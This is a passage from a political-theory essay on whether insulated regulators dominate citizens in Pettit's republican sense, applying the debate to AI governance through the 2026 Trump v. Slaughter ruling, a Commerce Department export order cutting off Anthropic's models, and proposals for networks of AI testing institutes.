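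Separate bodies can still share assumptions, however. Suppose patients with a fatal disease ask a medicines regulator to approve a risky drug, because they would rather take the risk than wait. The regulator refuses because the trials were too small. The patients appeal to an independent tribunal of pharmacologists, who agree that only trial results are relevant. The regulator has not judged its own cause, but neither body has considered the patients' complaint, which was about how much risk a dying person may accept. As Yang says of the American drug regulator, the FDA, there is no definitive answer to how much risk to accept for a likely benefit.

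The reply does not answer this version of the charge, which other critics support. Axtmann points out that Pettit never discusses how a society arrives at its norms of public argument, even though these norms rule out proposals that do not rest on considerations everyone accepts as relevant. Critics whom Yang cites say that minorities' complaints often fail by the standards the majority accepts. Pettit also wants complaints heard away from "the tumult of popular discussion" and even from parliament. That may protect an unpopular complainant from a hostile crowd, but it also makes it harder for her to persuade the public that the standard is wrong.

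Roussin (2013), in *Démocratie contestataire ou contestation de la démocratie ?*, reaches a similar view through history. Early modern democracies experimented with institutions, such as Pennsylvania's council of censors, through which citizens could monitor their elected representatives between elections. Independent authorities and expert commissions now do much of this work, with the aim of improving the quality of decisions. Roussin thinks this treats political conflict too much like a scientific controversy that better information could resolve. She argues that when such bodies have a near-monopoly on contestation and lack closer democratic control, they contest democracy itself.

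The patients would be better off if people from outside the profession sat on the tribunal, or if the legislature could tell it to consider how much risk patients are willing to take. But someone would then have to control the tribunal's members too, and it is not obvious where the chain of controllers would stop.

### Usurpation

Suppose that people can overrule a regulator whenever they like but have never needed to, and after fifty years most of them have stopped thinking about the matters it decides. The political theorist Patchen Markell would say that they may have lost a kind of freedom even though nobody dominates them. He calls this loss usurpation, which happens when someone takes over affairs in which people used to act for themselves. It can happen even if they control that person.

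Yang recounts two of Markell's examples. Roman citizens and magistrates resented the emperor Augustus partly because he could interfere with them as he pleased and partly because he left them so little to do in public life. In Asia, the East India Company introduced reforms in the name of the rule of law and secure property, and these reforms extended British officials' rule over the people they governed. Markell concludes that rulers can expand this kind of power by making it less arbitrary.

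Yang sees something similar in Pettit's republic. Pettit wants a lively public sphere, but he expects the state to create it by planning towns, building transport and communication networks, and supporting community broadcasting. Officials do most of this work, though citizens benefit from it.

In *Two Complaints about Undemocratic Exclusion*, Gray develops Markell's idea into a complaint about involvement, separate from the complaint about control that people make when someone dominates them. His example is a benevolent technocrat who follows every rule and serves her constituents' interests perfectly. They would probably accept her judgement if she asked them, but she never asks. He also mentions the International Monetary Fund stepping in to manage a country's fiscal policy.

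Gray supposes that the technocrat does not dominate anyone. On Pettit's later definition, however, the technocrat dominates her constituents unless they can stop her. Many cases of usurpation are therefore also cases of domination, and Pettit can condemn them without relying on Markell's argument. Testing that argument requires a case like the regulator that people could overrule but never do.

Yang anticipates Pettit's best reply to that case, which is that Markell relies on a different idea of freedom. Citizens already influence officials through the laws, and a welfare programme with settled routines leaves nobody dependent on a particular official's will. Insisting on more assumes that taking part in politics is valuable in itself, which many people in a diverse society do not believe. Yang grants that Markell's principle may lie outside Pettit's theory, but adds that participation is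 also useful, because people who take part in public affairs keep up the practice of contestation and are readier to resist a would-be master.

The reply answers Markell's original complaint, because Pettit never promised that free people would be politically active. It does not answer Yang's practical point. Hands-off control depends on people noticing when something has gone wrong and knowing what to do about it, and they may lose both abilities if a regulator does everything for them.

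Gray's remedy is a full and equal say for everyone in whose name a body decides. This would be hard to apply to a regulator that makes thousands of technical decisions a year. But Gray defines usurpation as displacing people's judgement *without their consent*, and citizens who vote to set up a regulator have agreed to let it judge some things for them. Their grandchildren have not agreed to this, but a mandate that expires unless the legislature renews it would at least give each generation a chance to decide whether to keep the regulator.

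### Yang's own remedy

Yang proposes giving up the sharp line between making laws and carrying them out, rather than having parliament control officials more tightly. The disability inspectors show that some discretion serves non-domination, and lawmakers who kept adding checks would treat all discretion as a threat. On Yang's view, a vague statute is unfinished rather than defective, and officials help finish it in public with the people it affects. Citizens could demand that officials defend their reasoning before forums of ordinary people, as well as prove that they obeyed the law.

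Yang illustrates the idea with Ellen Stewart's research on the Scottish health system. Officials and clinicians had long dominated its decisions, but in recent years patients and carers have joined oversight committees. Stewart found that their presence pushed the professionals, who had previously argued in narrow professional terms, to justify decisions by the interests of patients and the public. The new members also pressed for regular publication of data on services and their results.

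People like these could have helped the patients who wanted the risky drug by making the tribunal discuss the question it had left out. But Yang describes members who question and persuade, and does not show that they could overturn a decision. Yang rejects deliberative polls because they cannot compel officials, and the same objection applies to a committee that can only argue.

Yang also relies on the character of officials, and on the colleagues and communities who shape it. A police officer with wide formal discretion may still face criticism from other officers and the neighbourhood for using it badly. Yang supports this point with Lovett's more recent definition, under which power does not dominate when everyone can ignore the possibility that its holder will interfere. Lovett's example is a husband who would like to stop his wife from working, in a country where the law protects her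 job so firmly that she and her employer can ignore him.

The wife can safely ignore the possibility that her husband will abuse her because the law would stop him. People who ignore the possibility of abuse only because they trust an official are closer to the slave who trusts his kind master. Criticism from colleagues is some protection, but the colleagues are officials too, and they may protect one another. Yang's warning against ever more checks is sound where the checks would force officials to treat unlike cases alike, but it does not justify doing without an outside body that can reverse a decision. A citizens' forum that could send decisions back for reconsideration would leave officials free to use their judgement and give the people affected more than a chance to comment.

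## Two other remedies: control by elected leaders, or power divided among many bodies

Yang hopes to restrain officials by making them reason with the public. Other critics of insulated bodies think the power itself has to be rearranged. Some would put regulators under an elected leader who can dismiss them, while others would divide the regulators' power among many bodies so that none is strong enough to dominate.

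### Control by an elected president

A simple argument for elected control is that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. It became American constitutional law on 29 June 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will.

The FTC's five commissioners serve seven-year terms. They make rules with the force of law, enforce more than 80 statutes and collect civil penalties in the billions of dollars. The 1914 statute that created the commission let the president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.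 Slaughter sued, won in the lower courts and lost in the Supreme Court.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person. The president needs subordinates to help carry out the laws, he argued, and can take responsibility for them only if he can dismiss them. Roberts quoted James Madison, who told the first Congress in 1789 that a "chain of dependence" should run from the lowest officers up to the president, and from the president to the community. On this view, a commissioner whom the president cannot dismiss is not accountable to the president or, through him, to the community.

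Roberts also uses Alexander Hamilton's argument that sharing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", because each can blame the others and the public cannot tell whom to punish. This argument counts against dividing power as well as against insulating it.

According to the official summary of the ruling, commissioners who escape the president's oversight often become more subservient to Congress instead of answering directly to the people.

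Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, welcomes the decision for reasons a neo-republican would recognise. Writing for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian legal group, she says the FTC's commissioners could set policy, prosecute companies and decide disputes with "no meaningful check on their power". That is an exaggeration, since courts could review their decisions and Congress could cut the agency's budget or rewrite its statutes. But voters have a direct influence over a president that they lacked over the commissioners.

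Roberts was interpreting the American Constitution rather than asking who dominates whom. As a republican argument, his chain is weakest at the link between the president and the voters. Voters choose a president every four years and on all issues together, so someone who likes his tax policy but dislikes his FTC cannot vote on the two separately. They cannot vote out a president in his second term, because the Constitution bars him from running again, and can only punish his party.

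The ruling also fits awkwardly with the critics' own premise that citizens control the state mainly through legislation. The legislature had chosen to protect the commissioners, and the Court decided that the legislature had no power to do so. The president gained control over regulators partly at the expense of the legislature, the body the critics trusted most.

Nobody yet knows how far the ruling extends. Law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that its language is exceptionally broad and could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees. The Court left open whether it also covers certain other offices, including the Federal Reserve. In a separate decision that day, the Court found that Trump had denied a Fed official the chance to argue her case, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

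### The politicians' state

In an essay published in summer 2026 by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the writer asks what would replace the bureaucracy. Libertarians might have been expected simply to welcome its removal, since few people distrust bureaucrats more.

The essayist accepts the usual complaints that civil servants pursue their own interests, try to enlarge their bureaus and control the information that elected politicians need to supervise them. According to one database, the number of words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations tripled between 1970 and 2025, to about 1.37 million. But regulations are at least meant to be general rules. Rulers who govern without them, as in North Korea, rely on "naked commands". The essayist calls this kind of government the politicians' state and thinks it is more dangerous than a bureaucracy that has to follow rules.

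Some of the evidence comes from Trump's first year back in office. The Federal Register, which publishes new federal rules, shrank from 106,109 pages in 2024 to 60,917 in 2025. The number of restrictions in force still rose by 1.2 per cent, and Trump issued 225 executive orders, more than in any other year since at least 2016. The essayist concludes that commands and threats were replacing rules. The figures fit that conclusion but are too crude to establish it, because some executive orders set general policy and repealing a rule also takes up pages. The comparison with Hungary is more direct. Viktor Orbán's government replaced professional managers in the state sector with loyalists, and a new class of rich cronies grew up around him.

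Republicans also distinguish between rules and commands because people can plan around a published rule and hold an official to it. If a ruler can issue new commands at any time, people have to study his moods, as a slave studies his master's. But under Pettit's later definition, even a bureaucracy that follows its rules faithfully dominates people if they have no control over what the rules are. The essayist regards rule-bound bureaucracy as only the lesser evil, and adds that it can help a strongman, because once a state has accumulated enough regulations, a leader can usually find one to use against somebody.

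Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, applies the same worry to AI. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, was responding to a post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Several American politicians want a federal AI regulator. Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a new cabinet agency, Senator John Thune proposes an office that could block a model's release, and the Treasury proposes an industry body that reports to one of its officials. Gadinis objects that after *Slaughter* the president could fire whoever was in charge of any of these bodies.

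Gadinis says that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, but the Court did not go that far. The justices left room for independent bodies that exercise no executive power, and an institute that only tested models and published the results might qualify. An office that could block a release almost certainly would not, so Gadinis is right about the proposals that would give a regulator real power.

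Gadinis takes his alternative from accounting. In 1973 the profession set up a committee in London to write international standards. American securities regulators later refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it reformed, and in 2001 it separated its standard-setting board from the industry. Board members now work full time, give up their ties to firms and draw salaries from a foundation they do not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has had a veto over who sits on the board, but over nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions require companies to use the standards. Gadinis wants a similar board to write safety standards for AI developers, and independent auditors to check that each developer follows them.

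This would prevent a president from controlling the standards by creating another insulated body, even further from voters than the FTC was. Public regulators could block an appointment but not overturn a standard. The accounting board is acceptable on republican grounds mainly because each country decides whether to require its standards, and the United States has never required them. That safeguard is weaker for frontier AI, because a country that rejected the safety standard could expose its neighbours to the risk.

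### The June 2026 directive

The president can dismiss the head of the US Commerce Department at any time, so the department's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 is a reasonable test of what control by elected leaders is like for the people under it.

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for an export.

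The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but they did not have to approve this letter. The bureau's head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July. When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that another part of the department was responsible for assessing models.

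Anthropic had almost no formal notice. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately. The law firm HSF Kramer says in *License to model* (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

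*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides of the dispute over whether officials had warned the company informally. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way round Fable's safeguards, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He compared the result to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said that the technique was narrow and had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. If Sacks is right, the order was less sudden for Anthropic than it looked, though its customers had no warning on either account.

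Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter did give a reason: military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The government did not publish the letter, and until Bloomberg did so four days later, lawyers had to guess at its legal basis, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* did.

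Once lawyers could read the letter, they found that the reason it gave did not match the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, whereas his order covered all foreign nationals, even a nurse in Portugal. Lutnick also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export. Lutnick's order is close to what the Cato essayist describes, a leader finding an old rule that suits his purpose.

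### Appeals, courts and foreign users

The bureau's rules on *Appeals and Judicial Review* allow "any person directly and adversely affected" by one of its actions to appeal within 45 days. They do not say whether this includes "is informed" letters. If it does, the appeal goes to the under secretary who runs the bureau. He must give written reasons, but he has no fixed deadline, his decision is final, and the order stays in force while he considers the appeal unless he agrees to suspend it. To grant an appeal in this case, Kessler, who defended the order in public, would have had to overrule an order signed by his own superior. That would clearly breach Pettit's rule that nobody should be judge in their own cause.

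Companies that want to challenge a federal agency usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary or unlawful. Congress has exempted export controls from those provisions (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*), but people can still argue that an official exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. If a case depends on classified evidence, the government may show it to the judge but not to the challenger.

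Courts can still restrain the executive in cases like this, though slowly. In February and March 2026 the administration labelled Anthropic a risk to the defence supply chain and banned federal agencies from using its products. A judge struck down the label six months later, on 27 August, as Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In her order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), she called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

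Members of Congress could question the June order but did not have to approve it. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities and who would decide when to restore access (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Five Democratic senators were still asking about notice, rebuttal and appeal on 3 August (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). By then the dispute was over, after eighteen days of private negotiation between officials and the company.

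Foreigners had the least say. The appeal rules would let a foreign customer argue that the order harmed her directly, but they give foreign governments no role. The European Commission was assessing the practical impact after the models had gone offline, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) describes politicians around the world alarmed by their countries' dependence on American systems.

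The order in which access came back also favoured Americans. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved partners, whom Anthropic described as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5 again. The controls still applied to everyone else, as Axios noted in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day.

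### What the directive says about elected control

Defenders of elected control can find some support in these events. Everyone knew that Lutnick had signed the order and that he served at Trump's pleasure, so voters knew whom to blame. The government also changed course within three weeks, perhaps faster than an independent commission would have. If Sacks was right that the tool was dangerous, a regulator that gave long notice would have left it online while lawyers argued. Many of the defects came from secrecy and from the exemption that Congress had granted, neither of which a president needs in order to control a regulator.

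That is all true, but voters need to know more than who is responsible. In the passages Roberts quotes, Hamilton praised a single executive for its "secrecy" and "dispatch", and because the public could easily discover its misconduct. The June order was secret and quick, which made any misconduct harder to discover. For four days nobody outside the government and the company could read it, and Americans could judge whether Lutnick had acted well only from the two sides' rival accounts.

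The larger problem is that Madison's chain ends with "the community", which here means American voters. That leaves out a user in Nairobi or Lisbon, even though the order was about people like her. Better procedures could have given her notice and reasons, but not a share in choosing or dismissing the person with the power to cut her off.

That power also affects companies when nobody is using it. In June Trump had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government examine new models before release. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer take part, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. The Washington Examiner reported in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* that when Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June, he reserved the right to revise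 them later. That same day OpenAI, at the government's request, released its new model only to a small group whose names it had given to officials. These may all have been sensible precautions, but a company that volunteers because it has seen what happened to a rival is trying to avoid displeasing a master.

Congress could remedy part of this. A proposal in War on the Rocks would create a review agency by statute and put the burden of proof on the government. No restriction could last without an independently validated finding and a written decision, courts would review the result, and orders would lapse if the government missed its deadlines. Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, also accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process. After *Slaughter*, however, the president could probably dismiss the head of such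 an agency at will, so the limits on his power would have to come mainly from the statute itself.

### Dividing power among many bodies

If the problem is that one person or body has too much power, giving that power to another may not help. Rahman, a Cornell law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, defines domination as a concentration of unaccountable power, in government or in private hands. Rahman's *Anti-Domination and Administration* (2025) treats public agencies as both the main protection against such concentrations and a possible source of them.

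He says a government can weaken some agencies while removing limits on others. For example, it might dismantle the offices that protect workers from employers and lift restraints on immigration officers. A migrant worker would then have less protection from her boss and more to fear from the state, even if the total amount of government stayed the same.

Rahman thinks the familiar appeal to checks and balances is insufficient, even though the definition seems to favor dividing power. His reason is that existing agencies are often too weak or too slow to help the people who need them. If ten small regulators cannot restrain a large company, its customers are no better protected than before. Anyone who proposes dividing power therefore has to explain how each body will keep enough of it to do its job.

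Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports most of the September Call but doubts that a new global institution is wise. His main worry is that governments may have to rely on AI companies for the evidence needed to regulate them, because a few companies control the most advanced models, the computers and much of the expertise.

His model is the internet, which no single organisation runs. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries hand out network addresses, and ICANN coordinates domain names and other identifiers. Internet security developed in a similar way. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, the United States set up a response centre, but it never became a world authority. Other response teams formed in different countries and industries, and in 1990 some of them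 founded a forum, FIRST, to share what they learned.

Komaitis wants the national institutes that now test AI models to grow into a comparable network, so that "no single actor controls the knowledge needed to govern AI". An evaluator in Nairobi might notice failures in local languages that one in Silicon Valley would miss. The institutes would share incident reports and use common standards, so that others could reproduce a test done in Singapore. They would need controlled access to the models, and accreditation to show that they can handle sensitive systems.

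This would give the user in Nairobi an expert body that answers to her own government, which neither an American president nor a distant global board offers. It would also let institutes correct one another. If the American institute declared a model dangerous on weak evidence, the British or Indian institute could repeat the test and point that out.

### Gaps, weak enforcement and the most lenient body

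A network of evaluators divides the power to investigate AI models among many bodies, but it leaves the power to act, which a regulator also needs, with the governments and companies that already have it. According to CEPA, a think tank that works on European and American policy, both the American and the British governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Its review gave Britain no say when Lutnick cut off British users. Britain also could not have stopped the model's release in California if its institute had found a serious danger.

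Dividing power among many bodies is also open to Hamilton's complaint about committees, because each body can pass responsibility to another. Kessler's testimony is a small example. His bureau issued the order, but he pointed to another office for the analysis behind it. If two offices in the same department can do this, thirty institutes in thirty countries could do it far more easily. Suppose a model causes harm in a country with no institute of its own, after institutes elsewhere had each tested a different part of it. Each institute could truthfully say that the failure lay outside the part it tested.

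A strong developer may also look for the most lenient body. How much this matters depends on the rule that turns many verdicts into one decision. Imagine five institutes, each of which wrongly passes a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time and wrongly fails a safe one 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the results are as follows:

| Rule | Chance that a dangerous model gets through | Chance that a safe model is stopped |
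|---|---|---|
| One institute decides alone | 20% | 10% |
| Approval by any one of the five is enough | 67% | Almost zero |
| Any one of the five can block | Almost zero | 41% |
| The majority decides | 6% | 1% |

The second row shows the lenient-body problem. A developer that needs only one approval can keep applying until an institute makes a mistake, so a dangerous model is blocked only if all five catch it. In practice the developer would do even better, because it would start with the institute it expected to be easiest. Countries can avoid this by requiring their own approval before anyone sells a model to their citizens. But if a model could help someone attack computers anywhere, a country gains little from refusing it while its neighbour approves it.

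Giving every institute a veto is safer, but it gives each government the kind of power over other countries' users that Lutnick exercised in June. Majority voting is a good compromise because it keeps both kinds of mistake fairly rare. But it works only if the outvoted governments obey the result, and by agreeing to do so, the governments create an international authority with five members.

The figures also depend on the institutes making mistakes independently. The common tests in Komaitis's plan make results comparable, but institutes that all use the same test will tend to miss the same dangers. Institutes that all depend on what the developer chooses to show them will tend to do so too.

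Komaitis could reply that the internet has managed without a central ruler for decades, but he concedes that AI is a far more concentrated technology. The internet needed thousands of networks to cooperate, and a network that ignored the common standards mostly cut itself off, whereas a frontier developer that ignores an institute in Nairobi still has a working model. Somebody would also have to accredit the institutes and expel any that became too lenient, which would give them a good deal of central power.

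### What each remedy has to show

A single insulated body would give people one mandate to read and one place to complain. If it met the conditions Pettit's defence depends on, people could overturn its decisions, and a controller accountable to them could take back the body's power.

Supporters of elected control have to show that the leader in charge of a regulator answers to the people it affects and has little to gain from misusing it. They can make a fair case for a domestic regulator whose rules fall mainly on the country's own voters, if the legislature sets the grounds for action and an independent court can act in time. The case is much weaker for frontier models, because no national leader answers to most of the people who use them, and a leader who wants his own country's developers to win has a stake in the decision.

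Supporters of a network have to show that it could stop a dangerous model in the country least willing to stop it, and that the public could tell who was responsible if it failed. Komaitis's institutes could meet neither requirement without a binding rule for combining their verdicts. They would still be useful alongside a single authority, because states and citizens could use the results of their rival tests to challenge the authority's decisions.

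## Whether delegation removes domination or only moves it

Critics can object to every remedy so far by asking who controls the controller. Suppose an agency licenses AI models, a council of ministers can cancel its decisions, and a court can overrule the council. Nobody restrains the court, so if uncontrolled power is what makes a master, the judges are now the masters. If a board were added to oversee the judges, the board would become the master instead.

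This is the regress of controllers, which Pettit connects to an objection that Dante, Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant raised to the idea that a separate body could control a sovereign ruler.

The judges have less power than the agency, since they can only strike down a ban on a model or let it stand, but letting it stand may be enough to harm a company. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, argues that anyone able to check the state can harm a citizen by lifting the check, because the state will then do the harm for them. For example, judges who dislike a company can harm it by dismissing its appeals against the agency's bans.

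A chain of controllers can continue forever, end with someone unchecked, or lead back to someone already in it. Republicans who defend delegation need the chain to lead back in this way.

### The third-party problem

Suppose the agency refuses a small firm a licence, and only a minister can reverse the decision. He is a decent man and usually does. The firm is better off with him than without him, but it has a reason to keep him happy, much as a slave has a reason to flatter his master.

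Guillery argues in *Domination and enforcement* that if A can interfere with B, and B cannot prevent it as long as C is willing to let A go ahead, then B seems to be just as dominated as in the ordinary case. His main example is a democratic state, where one or two citizens whom the government persecutes can stop it only if many others come to their aid, so they depend on those others' goodwill. Guillery's argument applies Pettit's own standard, stated in 2012, that people's influence over government must not depend on the government's willingness to go along, or on any other agency's willingness to have it do so.

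Lovett and Pettit (2019) acknowledge in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that republicans disagree about how strict to be about who controls a power. Some think the person subject to it must control it herself, directly or indirectly. Others are satisfied if people allied with her control it, or if well-designed laws do. Both groups agree that the control must still protect her if the holder of the power turns hostile.

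On the strict view, the third-party problem makes almost every institution dominating, because hardly anyone can restrain a government or a regulator alone. On the looser view, whether people are dominated depends on why the third party helps. A minister who steps in only when he feels like it is a second master. A judge has much less choice if she must hear the case and give reasons, and would lose her post for refusing. But somebody has to be willing to remove her, so the same problem arises again with that person.

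### Simpson's impossibility argument

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that nobody who lives among other people could ever be free in Pettit's sense. Pettit claims that only an outside check removes domination, so a powerful person's kindness or moral principles do not count. He also claims that citizens protect themselves from the state by being ready to resist it together, through votes, protests, civil disobedience and, as a last resort, revolution. Simpson replies that citizens who can combine against a government can also combine against any one of their neighbours, and that this neighbour is therefore dominated, because only the others' decency holds them back.

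Simpson imagines three masters and a slave. Any two of the masters can overpower the slave, but none can alone. In one version, one master wants to hurt the slave and the other two refuse to help. The slave is then at the mercy of both, since either could decide to help. In another version, which differs only in what one master happens to want, all three are kind. Simpson thinks they still dominate the slave, who would be wise to stay on good terms with them.

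His more realistic case is a Dalit, a member of the group once called untouchables, who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. If an angry Brahmin looks for someone to join him in an attack, the Dalit is safe only if every bystander refuses. If the whole village comes to reject caste, he can draw his water without worrying. But only the villagers' convictions have changed, and by Pettit's rule those give him no protection.

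Pettit cannot easily deny that an unorganised crowd has power. Holidaymakers on a beach can save a drowning swimmer by forming a human chain, and they have this ability before anyone has linked arms. A people's ability to overthrow a government is of the same kind. If loose groups have such powers, everyone lives among groups that could overpower them, but if they do not, nobody controls the state. Simpson concludes that freedom always relies partly on other people's civic virtue, and that republicans should drop the rule that only outside checks count.

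Lovett and Pettit reply that a collection of people needs more than numbers to have a power. They describe a woman who runs through a park every evening, where any two of her neighbours could successfully attack her. Two neighbours who wanted to do so could not act together unless each knew that the other was willing and both saw a way to do it, such as a place to meet. Strangers seldom know this about each other, and in a healthy society it is risky to ask. By contrast, when a black customer enters a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, all the white customers know that the others would support anyone who ordered him out, so they dominate him even if nobody speaks.

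The same distinction is supposed to make popular control safe. Citizens may be ready to act together against a government that breaks the constitution, because they have civic groups and memories of past protests, without being ready to gang up on a neighbour. Guillery doubts that the two abilities stay separate. A public organised to defend good government may come to believe that good government requires acting against a minority, and it could use the same organisation to do so.

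Lovett and Pettit have a good answer about the park and a weaker one about the masters. They admit that three masters might reach an understanding so easily that the slave has good reason to fear them. But they say the masters do not yet have a power over him, and he fears the probability that they will acquire it. This distinction offers the slave little comfort, and it makes his position depend heavily on probability, as Carter and Kramer had argued.

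Their answer helps least with regulators. Ministers, judges and agency heads know one another and have offices, staff and regular meetings. Guillery points out that state officials already have the means to coordinate, so if enough of them wanted to persecute someone, they could.

Guillery suggests another reply for republicans, that perhaps only unequal dependence is objectionable. If everyone in a village depends equally on everyone else's restraint, nobody has a lower standing than anyone else. This may answer Simpson's example of the neighbours, but it doesn't answer the objection to a regulator's power over a company, because the company has no comparable power over the regulator.

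### Kolodny's rival diagnosis

Simpson thinks republicans ask for something impossible, while Kolodny thinks they have misdescribed what is wrong with being in another's power. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), quoted in Icardi's *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (2025), Kolodny calls non-domination an "unstable amalgam of rights against invasion and claims against inferiority". On this view, people who complain of domination are making two different complaints, one that somebody may attack or hinder them and the other that somebody ranks above them.

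Domination and inferiority differ in Kramer's example of a gentle giant who could crush a village but has gone to live alone on a hill. Republicans generally have to say that he dominates the villagers. Kolodny thinks nobody in the village is his inferior, because he neither uses his power nor has any dealings with them. He also thinks the republican complaint has no limit, since any group of people might join forces and harm someone.

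Kolodny argues that only human beings can rank above or below one another, so an organisation cannot be anyone's superior. He is concerned instead with how the officials inside it stand to everyone else. Pettit summarises Kolodny's conditions for officials to have power without being superiors. Impersonal reasons must justify the power, and officials must use it only for such reasons. Their decisions must also apply to themselves, and other citizens must have an equal opportunity to influence those decisions. Officials must answer to citizens, who must not have to answer to them in return. Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is strictly necessary.

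This seems to avoid the regress, because nobody has to find a final controller. But Pettit asks whether something forces officials to meet the conditions or whether they merely ought to. If something forces them, somebody has to do the forcing, and Kolodny faces the regress too. If they merely ought to, they can end citizens' subordination by choosing to behave well. Pettit makes a similar point about Torvald, the husband in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, who has power over his wife, Nora. If subordination is what is wrong, he says, Torvald's goodwill would be enough to solve her problem.

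Icardi thinks the two sides are closer than they look. She relies on Dorothea Gädeke, a republican who holds that power dominates only when social structures support it. A mugger who catches someone alone loses his power as soon as a passer-by appears, but if he is a man attacking a woman in a society whose norms favour men, his power over her does not depend on luck. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) answers that Gädeke is describing social hierarchy and calling it domination, which he takes to confirm his view that the republican idea mixes two things.

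The choice of theory makes little practical difference for a domestic regulator. A statute gives officials lasting power over people they deal with, so all these writers would want limits on it. The choice matters more when an organisation has power over distant strangers. A Kenyan hospital can lose its AI model because of a decision in California, even if no particular Californian ranks above its doctors. Republicans can say directly what is wrong with that, while Kolodny has to look for a person behind the decision who stands in some real relationship to the doctors.

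### Pettit's reply

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit answers both critics by separating two kinds of possibility. If an employer may fire a worker at will, it is possible *for* her to punish him for his politics. It is also possible *that* a stranger will one day buy the firm and acquire the same power. Only the employer dominates the worker now, though the worker may reasonably worry about the stranger if the sale is likely. The countless groups that might form and do someone harm likewise do not dominate that person now.

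Showing that the people as a whole do not dominate individuals takes a further argument, because the people must already be able to control the government. Pettit compares a town council with the lifeguards it hires for the beach. The council can consider any danger and decide what to do about it, while the lifeguards have ready-made plans for a few emergencies, such as a swimmer getting cramp or being carried out to sea. Citizens are like the lifeguards in that they have plans for voting, protesting and taking the government to court, but no plan for picking on one person. Similarly, drivers who follow the rules of the road can avoid collisions together without being able to attack cyclists together.

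Pettit argues, against Kolodny's point about lifting the check, that citizens' plan for restraining the government does not give them a plan to stop restraining it. Each citizen plays a part in the restraint because the others will. To stop, millions of people would have to act together, with no shared understanding of when or how.

This is a good reply, but it does not show that every popular power is harmless. Pettit himself says that lifeguards with unlimited power to decide who may swim would dominate the bathers. By the same reasoning, a country that lets voters decide by referendum whether a minority may build places of worship has given the people a ready-made plan for interfering with that minority.

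The reply also applies only to the people at large. A court, a council of ministers or an oversight board is like the town council, because it can meet, deliberate and decide to let an abuse go ahead. Kolodny's point therefore applies to every organised body between the regulator and the public. Pettit describes his remarks on popular control as sketchy and meant only to show that the idea is coherent. They show that the regress can end, but a defender of a particular regulator still has to establish that it does so in that regulator's case.

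### A chain or a circle

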